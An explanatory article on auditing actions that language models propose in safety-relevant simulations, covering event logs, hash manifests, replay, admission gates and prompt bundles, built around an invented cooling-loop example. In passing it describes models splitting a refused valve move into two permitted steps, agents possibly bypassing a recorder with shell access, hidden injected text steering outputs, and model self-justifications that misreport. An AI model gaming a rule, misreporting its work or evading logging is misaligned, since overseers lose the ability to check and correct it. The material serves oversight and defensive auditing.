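# Auditing AI-proposed actions in safety-relevant simulation: logs, provenance hashes and reproducible runs

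## What it takes to audit an action proposed by an AI

Auditing an AI-proposed action means using records to work out what an AI model proposed, why a person or a program accepted or refused it, and whether someone else could repeat the run. Engineers have begun to let large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) suggest a command to a valve, the shape of a part or a new setpoint (the value a controller tries to hold). They test each suggestion in a simulator before anyone relies on it. The simulator catches some bad suggestions, but an outsider can tell months later which suggestion it tested, under which rules and with which software, only if the engineers recorded enough at the time.

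That outsider may be a safety engineer in the same firm, a customer, a regulator or an accident investigator. They all have to work from records because they were not there.

### The loop from proposal to verdict

The runs to be audited all follow the same loop. A model reads the state of a system and proposes an action. A gate, which can be a rule, a program or a person, admits or refuses the proposal. A simulator then computes how an admitted action changes the system over time, and a person or a program accepts or refuses the result.

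In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) built such a loop for handling faults in process plants. One of their test cases is a simulated chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. When monitoring software detects a fault, one LLM-based component picks the operating state to aim for and another proposes new setpoints for temperature, liquid level and inflow. The simulator runs the proposal with the fault present. Deterministic rules then check the outcome against operating limits, recovery time and interlocks, which are automatic blocks on dangerous combinations of equipment states. If a check fails, the proposal goes back to the model with the reason. If the proposal still fails after five reprompts, a fixed fallback policy takes over.

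With the coolant valve stuck near its closed position, GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, found acceptable setpoints in all ten runs but typically needed about two reprompts. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four of ten. An auditor needs the refused attempts too, because a record of only the final setpoints would make a run with two refusals look like a success on the first try. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) has the gate write exactly one log entry per decision, and the entry for a refusal names the rule that the proposal would have broken.

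The order of the steps varies between systems. Vyas and colleagues run their rule check after the simulation. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) required an AI-written program for the geometry of a wing spar to pass 23 deterministic checks before any stress analysis used it. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a metal-printing workflow under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which a physics model explores the candidate decisions for the next layer, a routine scores them, and an LLM then chooses one. An auditor who finds "check passed" in a log therefore has to know whether the check examined the proposal or its simulated outcome.

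### A running example and the auditor's questions

The running example, including its numbers, is invented. A simulated cooling loop carries heat away from a machine. The coolant leaves the machine at 84 °C and is getting warmer, and the limit is 90 °C. The coolant valve is 40 percent open. A language model reads these values and proposes opening the valve to 55 percent. The gate's only rule is that no single step may move the valve by more than 20 percentage points, so it admits this 15-point step. The simulator runs ten minutes of plant time and returns a peak temperature of 86.2 °C. A program compares the peak with the limit and accepts the result.

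Six months later an auditor asks:

1. **What did the model see?** The temperature and the valve position, certainly, but also the instructions around them, and whether the 84 °C was a fresh reading or an old one.
2. **What did it propose?** The auditor needs the model's exact output and the command that the software made from it. Software that took "55 percent" as an increase would have sent 95 to the simulator.
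3. **Which rule admitted it?** This covers the wording and version of the 20-point rule, the values that the gate compared, and who had put the rule in force.
4. **Which versions ran?** The model, the gate, the simulator and the description of the plant inside it can all change in six months.
5. **Is the record intact?** Someone could have edited the 55 afterwards, or deleted an earlier proposal that the gate refused.
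6. **Can anyone repeat the result?** If so, how close to 86.2 °C does the second run have to come?

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has a similar list of five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The list omits repeatability, presumably because the paper is about agents that send emails and delete files, where nobody can recreate the original conditions. An auditor can rerun a simulation to check what happened, which isn't possible with a sent email.

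They also prove that if a rule depends on a field, and none of the log entries relevant to the rule contains that field, then nobody can tell from the log whether the run complied, however many other events the log holds. Suppose the cooling plant also required an operator's approval for any move above ten points. If the log had a temperature reading for every millisecond but no approval field, nobody could tell from it whether the 15-point move was allowed.

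*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) extends this from single actions to claims about many of them, such as "every valve move in March met the rule". The verdict on such a claim is supported, contradicted or undecidable. One authenticated violation contradicts it. Supporting a claim is much harder, because the auditor also needs evidence, from a record the agent does not write, that the log captured every move. The paper recommends fixing the policy, the period, the records and the decision rule before anyone looks at the data. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events, but it leaves those choices open.

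### Auditability, and its distance from being right

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents lists auditability among ten principles for managing their risks. Under this principle, what an agent decides and does must stay "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties throughout and after execution". For the cooling loop, reconstructible means that the record holds enough to trace the chain from the 84 °C reading to the final verdict. Verifiable means that the auditor need not take the operator's word for it. The record need not be published, since only authorised parties must have access, but "throughout" means that it cannot be pieced together only after an accident.

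Nian and colleagues distinguish auditability from accountability and auditing. The goal is accountability, which is the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. Auditability is the system property that makes accountability possible, and auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened.

Ordinary software logs are often inadequate for auditing an action proposed by an AI. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) contrasts them with audit records. Developers write log messages for their own debugging, in loose formats and wherever it seems useful. Nothing guarantees that the messages are complete or that anyone would notice an edit, and tagging the log "compliance" doesn't change this. Audit records follow a fixed structure and make tampering detectable, because their reader may be a regulator with only partial access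 to the system.

Explainability is a separate matter, which the Singapore Consensus covers under its own principle, legibility. The cooling-loop record can show completely why the gate admitted the proposal, because the rule just compares two numbers, but it may give no insight into why the model chose 55 rather than 50. Some systems prompt the model to write out its reasons. These belong in the record, but only as another output, because research at Anthropic suggests that such written reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer.

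A complete record can also document a mistake. Tan distinguishes the requirement, which engineers usually state in ordinary language, from its operational formalization, the version that a program can check. A checker may apply the formalization correctly even though it misses part of the requirement. For example, if the 20-point rule exists to prevent pressure surges, but surges depend on how fast the valve moves rather than how far, the 15-point step passes the gate and violates the rule's intent, even with a flawless log. A signature does not solve this problem either, because in Tan's account recorded human acceptance gives an artefact authority without making it correct.

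Whether an action is safe depends on the plant itself. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator can test actions only against faults that somebody has already modelled. An auditable run is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an action to be safe.

### Hash, manifest, harness and prompt bundle

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a widely used method, returns 256 bits whether the input is one line or a whole archive. Changing the valve command from 55 to 56 produces a very different hash, so two people can confirm that they hold the same file by comparing hashes. Nobody can recover the data from the hash except by guessing it, so an operator who keeps only the hash of a prompt can confirm a copy that someone else supplies but cannot show the auditor the prompt itself.

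A manifest is a machine-readable list of a run's components, with their versions and hashes. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework in which LLMs grade the output of other models, includes one. That manifest contains the exact command that started the run, the settings in effect at run time (including defaults), the software package versions, an identifier for the state of the code, and SHA-256 hashes of the system prompt and the prompt template. The manifest for the cooling loop would also list the simulator, the plant description and the gate's rule file.

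An auditor cannot answer the second question from a manifest alone. As Zhao and colleagues observe, a configuration shows what an agent could do, and only the record of a run shows what it did. The event log is that record, kept in time order by software that adds entries but never removes them. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) goes further and makes the log the source of truth, from which the software recomputes the rest of the agent's state. An auditor can then use an ordinary query to find what the agent believed before a rule changed.

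The harness is the software that assembles the model's input, calls the model and carries out the tool calls the model requests. In *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that extend and improve themselves, the model's input is a pure function of the log, so anyone with the log and the right version of the harness can recompute that input. A harness without this property has to save the actual input.

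The prompt bundle is everything that determines the text sent to the model: the system prompt (the standing instructions), the templates, the values the harness inserts into them, the tool definitions and any worked examples. In the cooling loop, the sentence "The valve is at 40 percent" comes from a template and a sensor value. The auditor needs both, because a template that mislabelled the 40 as a flow rate could change the proposal even if the plant data stayed the same.

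### Replay, rerun and degrees of sameness

A replay repeats a run using the recorded model outputs instead of calling the model again. A rerun makes new calls to the model, the simulator or both. A replay of the cooling loop feeds the stored "55 percent" to the gate and the simulator, so it tests everything downstream of the model. A rerun that includes the model may produce 50 or 60 instead, because language models can give different outputs for identical inputs.

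*ForkSCOPE* (2026), a pipeline that uses LLM prompts inside scripted stages, stores every model response under a hash of the prompt text, model identifier, input and required output format. When someone repeats an unchanged stage, the software retrieves the stored response and returns byte-identical output. If the store is empty, it makes every call again, and the results can differ. Byte-identical output is good evidence that the storage works but no evidence of the model's stability, so *ForkSCOPE* tests stability separately with the store emptied.

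Vendors and researchers use "replay" more loosely than this. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) identifies seven claims the word can refer to. Applied to the cooling loop, they are roughly as follows.

| Claim | What it means in the cooling loop |
|---|---|
| Byte | The stored file is the same in every byte |
| Trace | The same events appear in the same order |
| Projection | Working through the logged events gives the same state, with the valve at 55 percent |
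| Path | The same model calls, tool calls and actions occur in sequence |
| Decision | The verdict is again "accepted" |
| Execution | The code runs again on stored outputs, with no live calls |
| Environment | Anything outside the run, such as a valve on a real plant, is in the state that the log implies |

The execution claim comes closest to replay in the sense used here. None of the seven claims guarantees the rest on its own. For example, a second run could propose 60 percent and still end in acceptance, which would reproduce the decision but not the path to it. An auditor told that a system offers "deterministic replay" has to ask which of these claims the operator is making.

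Comparing numerical results raises a similar problem. Two results are bit-identical when every bit matches, and equal within a tolerance when they differ by no more than a stated amount. If the repeated simulation gives a peak of 86.2000001 °C instead of 86.2 °C, the results are equal within any sensible tolerance but not bit-identical. Comparing hashes tests only for bit-identity, because results that differ even in the last digit have unrelated hashes.

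Near a limit, two runs can agree within the tolerance but still get different verdicts. Peaks of 89.999 and 90.001 °C agree to within 0.01 °C, but only the first is below the 90 °C limit. The auditor therefore has to compare the verdicts as well as the temperatures. Someone should also set the tolerance before the second run, because afterwards it is too easy to pick one that the results meet.

### Why an ordinary simulation record falls short

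A conventional simulation record lists the input files, the software versions and the configuration. Tan notes that fixing these makes a deterministic tool's outputs repeatable, but warns that repeatability is not validation. When a language model proposes the 55 percent, the record lists it as an input value, just as if an engineer had typed it. The record has no place for the prompt, the model's reply or any earlier replies that the gate refused.

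Souza and colleagues describe the same gap in provenance systems for scientific computing, which record the inputs, versions and steps that produced a result. These systems typically treat a workflow as a fixed graph of tasks. Some agent frameworks store prompts and responses, but separately from the rest of the workflow, so the link from a prompt to its consequences is missing. *PROV-AGENT* adds this link by extending W3C PROV, a web standard for describing data, activities and the agents responsible for them, with entries for prompts, model calls and responses. An engineer can then trace a decision back to the input behind it, or forward to every output it affected. Tracing forward is important in the metal-printing case because the decision for each layer feeds into the next, and a print can have thousands of layers. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live link between the printer's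 sensors and the simulation was still under development.

A lost model reply is harder to recover than a lost simulation result, which an engineer can often recompute from the inputs. *ForkSCOPE* reports that a model name can later point to a newer version, so the same call reaches a different model. The run plans in *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring enterprise AI systems, record no seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) for any system, because the services did not support or expose one. They also list some settings only as "provider default", without a value. If the cooling loop's operator did not store the "55 percent" when it arrived, asking the model again may produce a different number, with no way to tell which one the gate received.

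## Recording the proposal, the check and the simulated outcome

The harness writes eight entries for each decision during the run. They share a decision number, and each has its own time, an attempt number and the name of the component that wrote it. The entries for the 55 percent proposal in the cooling loop could look like this, with some further invented details.

| Entry | Cooling loop, decision 412, attempt 1 |
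|---|---|
| Observed state | Coolant at 84.0 °C and rising, valve at 40 percent; sensor time 14:02:05 |
| Context sent to the model | The complete request: standing instructions, filled-in template, tool definitions, settings, and the model name that the harness requested |
| Raw response | The reply exactly as it arrived, with "55 percent" and a sentence of justification; the model name that the provider reported |
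| Parsed action | Set valve to 55 percent (absolute position); parser version 7 |
| Gate decision | Admitted; step rule version 3; inputs 40 and 55; step of 15 against a maximum of 20 |
| Human approval | Not required under step rule version 3 |
| Simulator result | Run completed; valve reached 55 percent; peak of 86.2 °C within ten minutes; versions of the simulator and the plant description |
| Final disposition | Accepted; 86.2 °C against a limit of 90 °C; acceptance check version 2 |

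The harness should take the observed state from the plant software rather than the prompt, because a difference between the two points to an error in the prompt template. In a simulation, it can also store the true value beside the measured one. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated chemical plant for testing actions that LLMs propose. One of its faults makes the reactor pressure read 1.2 bar too low, and the controllers use this wrong reading while the protective interlocks use the true pressure. An auditor needs both values, because a proposal that looks reckless given the true pressure can be sensible given the reading.

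### What the model received

The context entry must contain everything the harness sent, including text that no user typed. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduces TRACE, a framework for experiments on AI agents that logs this material. Before each model call, TRACE saves both the complete context that the harness has assembled and the serialized request, which is that context in the exact form sent to the model's provider. The two can differ because the harness works with several providers and converts the context into each one's format. If the conversion dropped a tool definition, an auditor could find the loss only in the request.

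In Hagar's own experiment, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from fixed search results, in 3,000 trials. In some trials, the harness inserted a one-sentence message, hidden from the user interface, saying that the user likes to read a particular publisher. That publisher then appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A sentence about a houseplant had no detectable effect. The size of the effect is weak evidence of how much hidden text would change valve settings, but an engineering harness can insert remembered text in the same way, and a log of only the visible question and answer would omit the cause.

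Long runs are another reason to save the context again at each call. When the history grows too long, many harnesses replace older parts with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark in which the summaries kept, on average, only 17 percent of the users' constraints. The 20-point rule could therefore appear in the cooling loop's full transcript but be missing from the context the model received at the hundredth call.

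TRACE also records two model names, the one the harness requested and the one the provider reported. In the cooling loop, the harness might request a general name and receive a dated version. If the date changes between March and April, the auditor at least knows that the proposals came from different versions. Matching names are weaker evidence that the version stayed the same, since the reported name is only the provider's statement.

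### From the reply to the command

The harness should save the model's reply before any software interprets it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) keeps the action the model proposed and the command that ran in separate fields. It stores the proposal as structured data, with a tool name and arguments, and leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

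The cooling loop's log needs the model's raw reply as well as the structured data. If the log held only the number 95, nobody could tell whether the model had written 95 or the parser had added 55 to 40. The log also keeps any justification in the reply, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

The command can also change after parsing. For each quantity that the controllers can adjust, OperAItor distinguishes four values: what the ordinary controller requested, what it became after the supervisory request, what remained after the safety interlocks, and what the plant received. A fault can make the last two values differ. For example, if the simulated coolant valve is commanded to 55 percent but jams at 48, a log with only the command would make the proposal look too weak, even though the valve never reached 55 percent.

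### The gate's decision and the model's justification

Suppose the model's reply ends with "this is a 15-point move, within the limit". The gate must not use this claim as an input. If the valve had meanwhile moved to 30 percent, the step would be 25 points, although the claim would still match the data in the prompt. A gate entry that repeated the claim would wrongly record the move as within the limit. The entry should therefore contain the values the gate itself read, the rule and its version, and the result of the comparison.

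ADMIT, one of the gates in OperAItor, enforces this separation. With each proposal, the model must submit a form that cites its evidence, names the hazard and lists the procedural checks. The gate looks up the citations in a ledger that the platform, not the model, fills with measurements, alarms and interlock states. It treats an LLM's diagnosis as an untrusted hypothesis, which cannot satisfy a requirement for evidence. In an offline test, the gate blocked 12 of 20 proposals that Vyas and Mercangöz had designed to be inadmissible. Of the 12 it blocked, four involved bypassing a protective function, six lacked the evidence for a drastic measure, and two skipped steps in the operating procedure.

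Human approval needs a separate entry, even when the rules don't require approval, because a blank field could also mean that someone forgot to ask. Bindschaedler and colleagues record who approved, when, and what the approver saw on the screen. For real use, they recommend a signature that ties the approval to one action. Shah and Kathrotia add a count of how often the harness has used each approval, since an agent that retries or resumes after a crash can use the same approval twice. For example, it could reuse an operator's approval of a move from 40 to 55 percent for a second move, from 55 to 70, that the operator never approved.

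### Five ways to check a proposal

The gate entry should also name the kind of check. OperAItor compares five kinds of check on the same plant, where a reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and a distillation column purifies the acetone. The model may change setpoints and throughput, start standby pumps or request auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling, but it cannot control the eleven protective interlocks. Vyas and Mercangöz wrote 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, and 18 of them end in a plant stop if no agent intervenes.

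Every proposal first goes through a test of whether the interface can execute it. In the first configuration, the harness then dispatches the proposal without further checks. In the second, the same LLM judges the proposal in a further call. The third runs each proposal for 30 minutes on a digital twin, here an exact copy of the simulated plant, and compares the result with doing nothing. The fourth applies ADMIT's deterministic rules on evidence, hazards, authority and procedure, without predicting physical effects. The fifth adds a 30-minute projection to those rules.

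The projection uses a safety margin of (*L* − *s*)/(*L* − *n*), where *L* is an upper limit, *n* the normal value and *s* the current value. The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The gate takes the smallest margin over the 30 minutes. It refuses a proposal that crosses a limit or whose margin is more than 0.2 below the margin for no action. If the cooling loop normally ran at 80 °C, a peak of 86.2 °C would give a margin of (90 − 86.2)/(90 − 80) = 0.38. To recompute the verdict, an auditor would also need the margin for no action, so the log must include the run in which nobody touched the valve.

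The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. Under repeated decisions, the agent could act again every five minutes while the monitoring software still detected a fault. Under event-driven decisions, it acted once per fault episode unless a new top-priority alarm or pump failure occurred.

| Model and schedule | No check | LLM judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
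| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

No check was best in every case. The clearest gains came from the rules with Llama 3.2 3B, and from the twin and the rules with GPT-5 nano under repeated decisions. The LLM judge made results slightly worse in those two rows. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. The models are also small and at least a year old. The paper also reports savings in dollars, but fixed charges for plant stops make up about 90 percent of the loss without an agent, so these figures largely repeat the stop counts.

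The twin also had advantages that a twin of a real plant would lack. It started from the plant's exact state and used the same equations, and the plant's clock stopped while the model and the checks ran. With GPT-5 nano, an event-driven decision took about 8 seconds without a check, 28 with the rules and 118 with the twin.

When a single pump failed, the unchecked Llama model issued no command, but under the rules it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the required form and the feedback on refusals may have guided it, though the experiment cannot separate these effects from that of the rules. If they are right, asking a model to fill in an audit form changes what it proposes, so the form belongs in the prompt bundle with the other instructions.

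A check can also miss delayed consequences. In one scenario with a slowly failing vent valve, the agent without a check and the agent with the LLM judge kept adjusting throughput and pressure. Both plants stopped about four hours into the run, after the fault had gone, because a drum elsewhere in the process had run low. A 30-minute projection doesn't extend that far. The simulator entry should therefore include the time horizon, for example "86.2 °C within ten minutes" rather than just "86.2 °C".

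The fault-tolerant control study by Vyas and colleagues, which shares two authors with OperAItor, uses separate agents for simulation and validation. They tested a batch mixing unit as well as the reactor with the cooling jacket. Recovery of the mixing unit requires a sequence of discrete commands that move it through permitted states, so its log has to preserve the order of the commands as well as their values.

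Time matters more in that study than in OperAItor's paused plant. A safety system takes over if no valid action arrives within a set time, so a good proposal can fail because it is late. The log must therefore include the deadline and the times of each attempt and the handover.

### Refused proposals, retries and unreadable replies

With GPT-5 nano and repeated decisions, OperAItor's digital twin accepted the first proposal in only 3 percent of decisions, so a log of final actions would leave out nearly all first proposals. Each decision allowed up to four proposals, and the model received feedback after each refusal. The second proposal is partly a response to that feedback, so an auditor who sees only the second proposal can't fully explain why the model made it.

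In the cooling loop, the model might first propose 65 percent, a 25-point step. The gate refuses the proposal and returns the rule. The model then proposes 60 percent, which is exactly the 20-point maximum, and one step later 80 percent. Each admitted step obeys the rule, but the valve has moved 40 points in a few minutes. With the refusal in the log, an auditor can see that the model first proposed a larger opening than the rule allows in one step, then reached it in two permitted steps.

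A log should record why a proposal was refused, as well as the refusal itself. The twin mostly refused proposals because its projection showed no full recovery or predicted a stop. The ADMIT rules more often refused them because of problems with the form, such as missing procedure steps or evidence that was not in the ledger. If the model corrects the form without changing the commands, OperAItor's event-driven version checks the form again and does not count a new intervention. Labelling both kinds of refusal "refused, then accepted" would wrongly suggest that the plan had changed in cases where only the form had been corrected.

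The twin can also reverse a refusal. If no proposal is expected to achieve full recovery, it can dispatch the best one it refused, as long as that one is better than doing nothing. The disposition entry must then identify which attempt the harness used.

The log should also include replies that the parser cannot read. Suppose the model writes "open the valve a little more" and the parser, finding no number, defaults to the current setting of 40 percent. Without the raw reply and the parser's error, the log would show a decision to leave the valve alone, even though the model proposed opening it further.

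Simulator failures also need their own label. OperAItor counts a run as a plant stop when the equations fail to solve, but stores the cause separately because a numerical breakdown is not a protective shutdown. In *AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026), an LLM agent chooses and sizes energy equipment for a building. The system's scripts similarly distinguish designs that are worse than the current best from those that leave demand unserved, fall outside the permitted range or crash the simulation.

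### Why the harness writes the log

Shah and Kathrotia have the harness keep this log, because a log written by the model may be wrong about what the model read or why it acted. The harness writes a record whenever content moves between the model's context, its memory and the outside world, and saves it in a store that the agent cannot modify.

AutoEnergyDesign keeps an automatic log and a diary written by the agent. One small program runs automatically before every shell command and blocks invalid designs. Another runs after every command and logs each simulated trial, kept or discarded, with its full parameters. Before each simulation, the agent writes its reasons and the effect it expects in the diary. Buonanno and colleagues regard the log as reliable and the diary as possibly wrong. The diary is still useful because an auditor can compare each prediction with the result.

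Shah and Kathrotia tested the fuller record on 240 runs, half of them with planted faults such as a reused approval or a constraint lost in a summary. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7 percent of the violations, while the full record exposed 98.3 percent, without false alarms. They chose both the faults and the fields, so the score mainly confirms that the fields cover the failures they had in mind. Still, the result suggests that a log of commands without context and approvals misses many violations.

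Writing the log in the harness doesn't make it complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and an agent with shell access might find a way to do that. In AutoEnergyDesign, the agent could have edited any file, though it was instructed to leave the simulator and the automatic scripts alone. The team checked afterwards whether it had complied, using session transcripts and the version history. A simulator that counts its own runs provides another check, since 51 runs against 50 logged proposals would mean that one went unrecorded.

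### What the logging costs

Recording takes negligible computing time compared with a model call. Shah and Kathrotia timed their code over 20,000 records. Seven of the eight record types took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds. Summary records took 81.6 microseconds because the code compares identifiers before and after summarization. The average record was 524 bytes.

They also cite about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for a log with tamper detection. These figures come from *Agent Flight Recorder*, whose abstract presents them as what the system adds, but the paper's measurements show that they are totals. Plain logging in JSON, a common text format, already took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. One event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the software was sealing and signing a batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues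 used mostly synthetic events on a single computer. Even so, eight entries at 48 microseconds take less than half a millisecond, compared with the 8 seconds that OperAItor's fastest configuration needed for a decision.

The byte counts mainly cover identifiers, hashes and short fields. The full prompts and replies take more room. With GPT-5 nano, the OperAItor configuration that used the most tokens (the word fragments that models process) used 8 million over 20 scenarios. At about four bytes per token, that is about 32 megabytes, so saving disk space is a poor reason to discard prompts.

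Structured logs are easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one gate decision. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the proper field returned only the correct one. They wrote the incident and the queries themselves, but the result is plausible, since a common word like "policy" can match many unrelated entries in a large log.

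### Secrets, personal data and the provider's copy

A log of every prompt can include operators' names, confidential plant data and passwords that a tool returned. The request to the provider also contains the operator's access key, which the harness should remove before writing to the log because no auditor needs it. If the harness removes anything else, it should leave a marker so that the auditor doesn't mistake the shortened text for what the model received.

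Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping short records in the log and the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. For sensitive identifiers they suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. An ordinary hash offers little protection for short values. A valve position in whole percent has only 101 possibilities, so anyone can hash them all and compare the results with the recorded hash.

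The Flight Recorder encrypts the content of each event under its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just those three keys. The operator can also erase personal data without breaking the log by destroying keys, but must destroy the key for the whole batch, because the software can derive the individual keys from it. The other events in the batch then become unreadable too, unless the operator re-encrypts them first. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether erasing data this way satisfies European data protection law.

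Erasure also conflicts with the audit, because a surviving hash cannot show what input the model received. Before the run, the operator should set a retention period that lasts at least as long as anyone may rely on the simulated result.

The model provider may hold a copy of the same requests and replies, but an operator should not count on it. The provider decides how long to keep the copy, the terms can differ between products and contracts, and an outside auditor may have no right to see it. Deleting a name from the operator's log doesn't delete it from the provider's systems. It makes sense to save the provider's retention terms in force on the day of the run with the run's other documents.

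## Freezing prompts and configurations in a run manifest

The event log records what happened during a run, but much of the outcome depends on inputs chosen before the run starts, such as the model's instructions, the gate's rule and the simulator's settings. To freeze a run, the operator fixes these inputs and lists them with their hashes in a manifest. The harness recomputes the hashes at launch and does not start the run if any of them differs from the manifest.

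Suppose the operator freezes the cooling loop's configuration in a manifest on Monday, and on Tuesday a colleague raises the maximum step in the rule file from 20 to 25 points. On Wednesday the harness finds that the rule file no longer matches the manifest, and stops. Someone then has to restore the old file or issue a new manifest. The harness should also run with the same bytes it hashed instead of rereading the file, which could change between the two reads.

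*IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) applies this rule strictly in the enterprise protocol that appeared earlier as *IBIB*. Its software hashes a plan covering the tasks, the complete requests, the system's configuration and the harness, and adds results to an existing run only if the plan's hash still matches. Even a difference the evaluator believes is immaterial forces a new run, so nobody has to argue about which differences matter.

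Freezing a configuration still allows later updates. *AgentWeave* (2026), which selects tools for language models, gives evaluations on newer benchmark versions a new study identifier. It pins versions to tie each result to a specific software environment, not to claim that the environment will always be the right one.

The manifest has to exist before the run. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, warns that a manifest reconstructed afterwards can omit the condition that changed the result.

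### The parts of a prompt bundle

| Part | In the cooling loop | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and templates | A sentence with a gap for the valve position | The files, byte for byte |
| Inserted values | 84.0 °C, 40 percent, the date | Each value with its name and source, for every call |
| Tool definitions | A "set valve" command that accepts 0 to 100 percent | The definitions as sent to the model |
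| Retrieved documents | Two passages from the pump manual | The passages, their order and the version of the manual |
| Chat template | The code that joins the messages into one text and marks who wrote each | The file, if the operator runs the model |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0, at most 1,024 tokens of output | The values in effect, including defaults |

Decoding settings control how the model generates its reply, and they can change the result as much as the text it receives. Verma ran one model on the same 1,319 mathematics problems with different limits on reply length. The model scored 0.08 percent with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18 percent with 1,024, because the short limit cut off nearly every reply before the answer. In the cooling loop, a limit that is too low could also cut off "55 percent".

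The parts also depend on each other. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents. In one, Pi, each tool adds its own guidelines to the system prompt, so adding a tool also changes the instructions. Another, OpenCode, picks one of nine base prompts by looking for strings such as "claude" or "gpt-" in the model's name. If the cooling loop used a harness like this, switching models would also switch the instructions, and an engineer comparing the models' proposals would be measuring both changes at once. In Codex, the prompt for GPT-5.2 had a rule against committing code, but the prompt for GPT-5.5 did not. An engineer who thought they had updated only the model could easily miss that such a rule was gone.

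### Why the template and the final text both matter

Some projects hash only the template. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) publishes hashes of its prompt templates, but these don't cover the question and passages inserted for each case. The hashes are a useful check that the instructions stayed the same across the 2,417 questions in a run, but they can't establish what the model received for any one question. Mini-SWE-Agent, also among the eleven coding agents, inserts details of the computer's operating system into its template, so two machines can send different prompts with the same template hash. Likewise, the cooling loop's template hash would be the same whether the model received a reading of 84 °C or 48 °C.

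The final prompt text, with all values filled in, shows what the model received but not where each part came from. Suppose it contains the sentence "Moves of up to 40 points are acceptable during start-up." An operator may have written this into the template as an instruction, or the harness may have copied it from the pump manual. If it was copied, the model may have followed a sentence that nobody at the plant meant as an instruction. An auditor with only the final text can't tell which happened. Another team would also have to work out which numbers were inserted before reusing the text with a different temperature.

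An operator can test the record by filling the stored template with the stored values. The result should match the stored text exactly. If it doesn't, the harness added or changed something that the bundle doesn't list.

### A manifest for the cooling loop

In this invented manifest, the hashes are placeholders, shortened to four characters.

```json
{
  "format": "cooling-run/1",
  "model": {
    "revision": "valve-advisor@5d20c1e",
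    "engine": "vllm 0.11.0",
    "chat_template": "sha256:07fe...",
    "temperature": 0,
    "max_output_tokens": 1024,
    "seed": "17"
  },
  "prompt_bundle": {
    "system_prompt": "sha256:b81c...",
    "user_template": "sha256:3a90...",
    "tool_definitions": "sha256:e44d...",
    "pump_manual": "sha256:610b..."
  },
  "harness_commit": "88ac2f1",
  "gate_rule": {"version": 3, "file": "sha256:c7d2..."},
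  "simulator": {
    "commit": "f02b9d4",
    "container": "sha256:19ee...",
    "plant_description": "sha256:a5c3...",
    "solver": {"method": "rk4", "step_s": 0.1, "duration_s": 600},
    "initial_state": "sha256:2f7a...",
    "heat_load": "sha256:d016...",
    "noise_seed": "4012"
  },
  "acceptance": {"version": 2, "peak_coolant_c_below": 90}
}
```

The operator runs this model, so the manifest can record the exact revision of its weights and the software engine that runs it. The harness commit identifies one saved state of the harness source code, which includes the parser and the code that fills the template. The container digest is the hash of a packaged software environment, including the simulator's libraries.

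The solver settings determine how the simulator steps through time. If the steps are too long, the simulator could miss a brief temperature peak. The initial state has to include everything the simulator keeps in memory, such as the temperature at each point along the pipe, not just the two numbers shown to the model.

Under the acceptance entry, a peak of exactly 90 °C fails. The entry is in the manifest before the run, so changing the limit after seeing the result would change the hash.

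The heat load is the heat the machine gives off during the ten minutes, and neither the model nor the gate controls it. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) includes an equivalent, outside shocks, in its economic simulations, where a language model proposes moves such as a change in interest rates. The paper notes that a simulated step can be reproduced from the simulator version, its calibration, the initial state, the action and the path of those shocks. It also proposes that saved steps carry hashes of the model, calibration and reward, so that nobody reuses an old result after one of these has changed. The main experiments still lack results, so the plan is sensible but untested.

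The manifest can't list every inserted value in advance. The first temperature comes from the initial state, but later ones depend on what the model proposes and what the simulator returns, so they belong in the event log. The passages that the harness retrieves from the manual also belong there, although the manual itself can be frozen.

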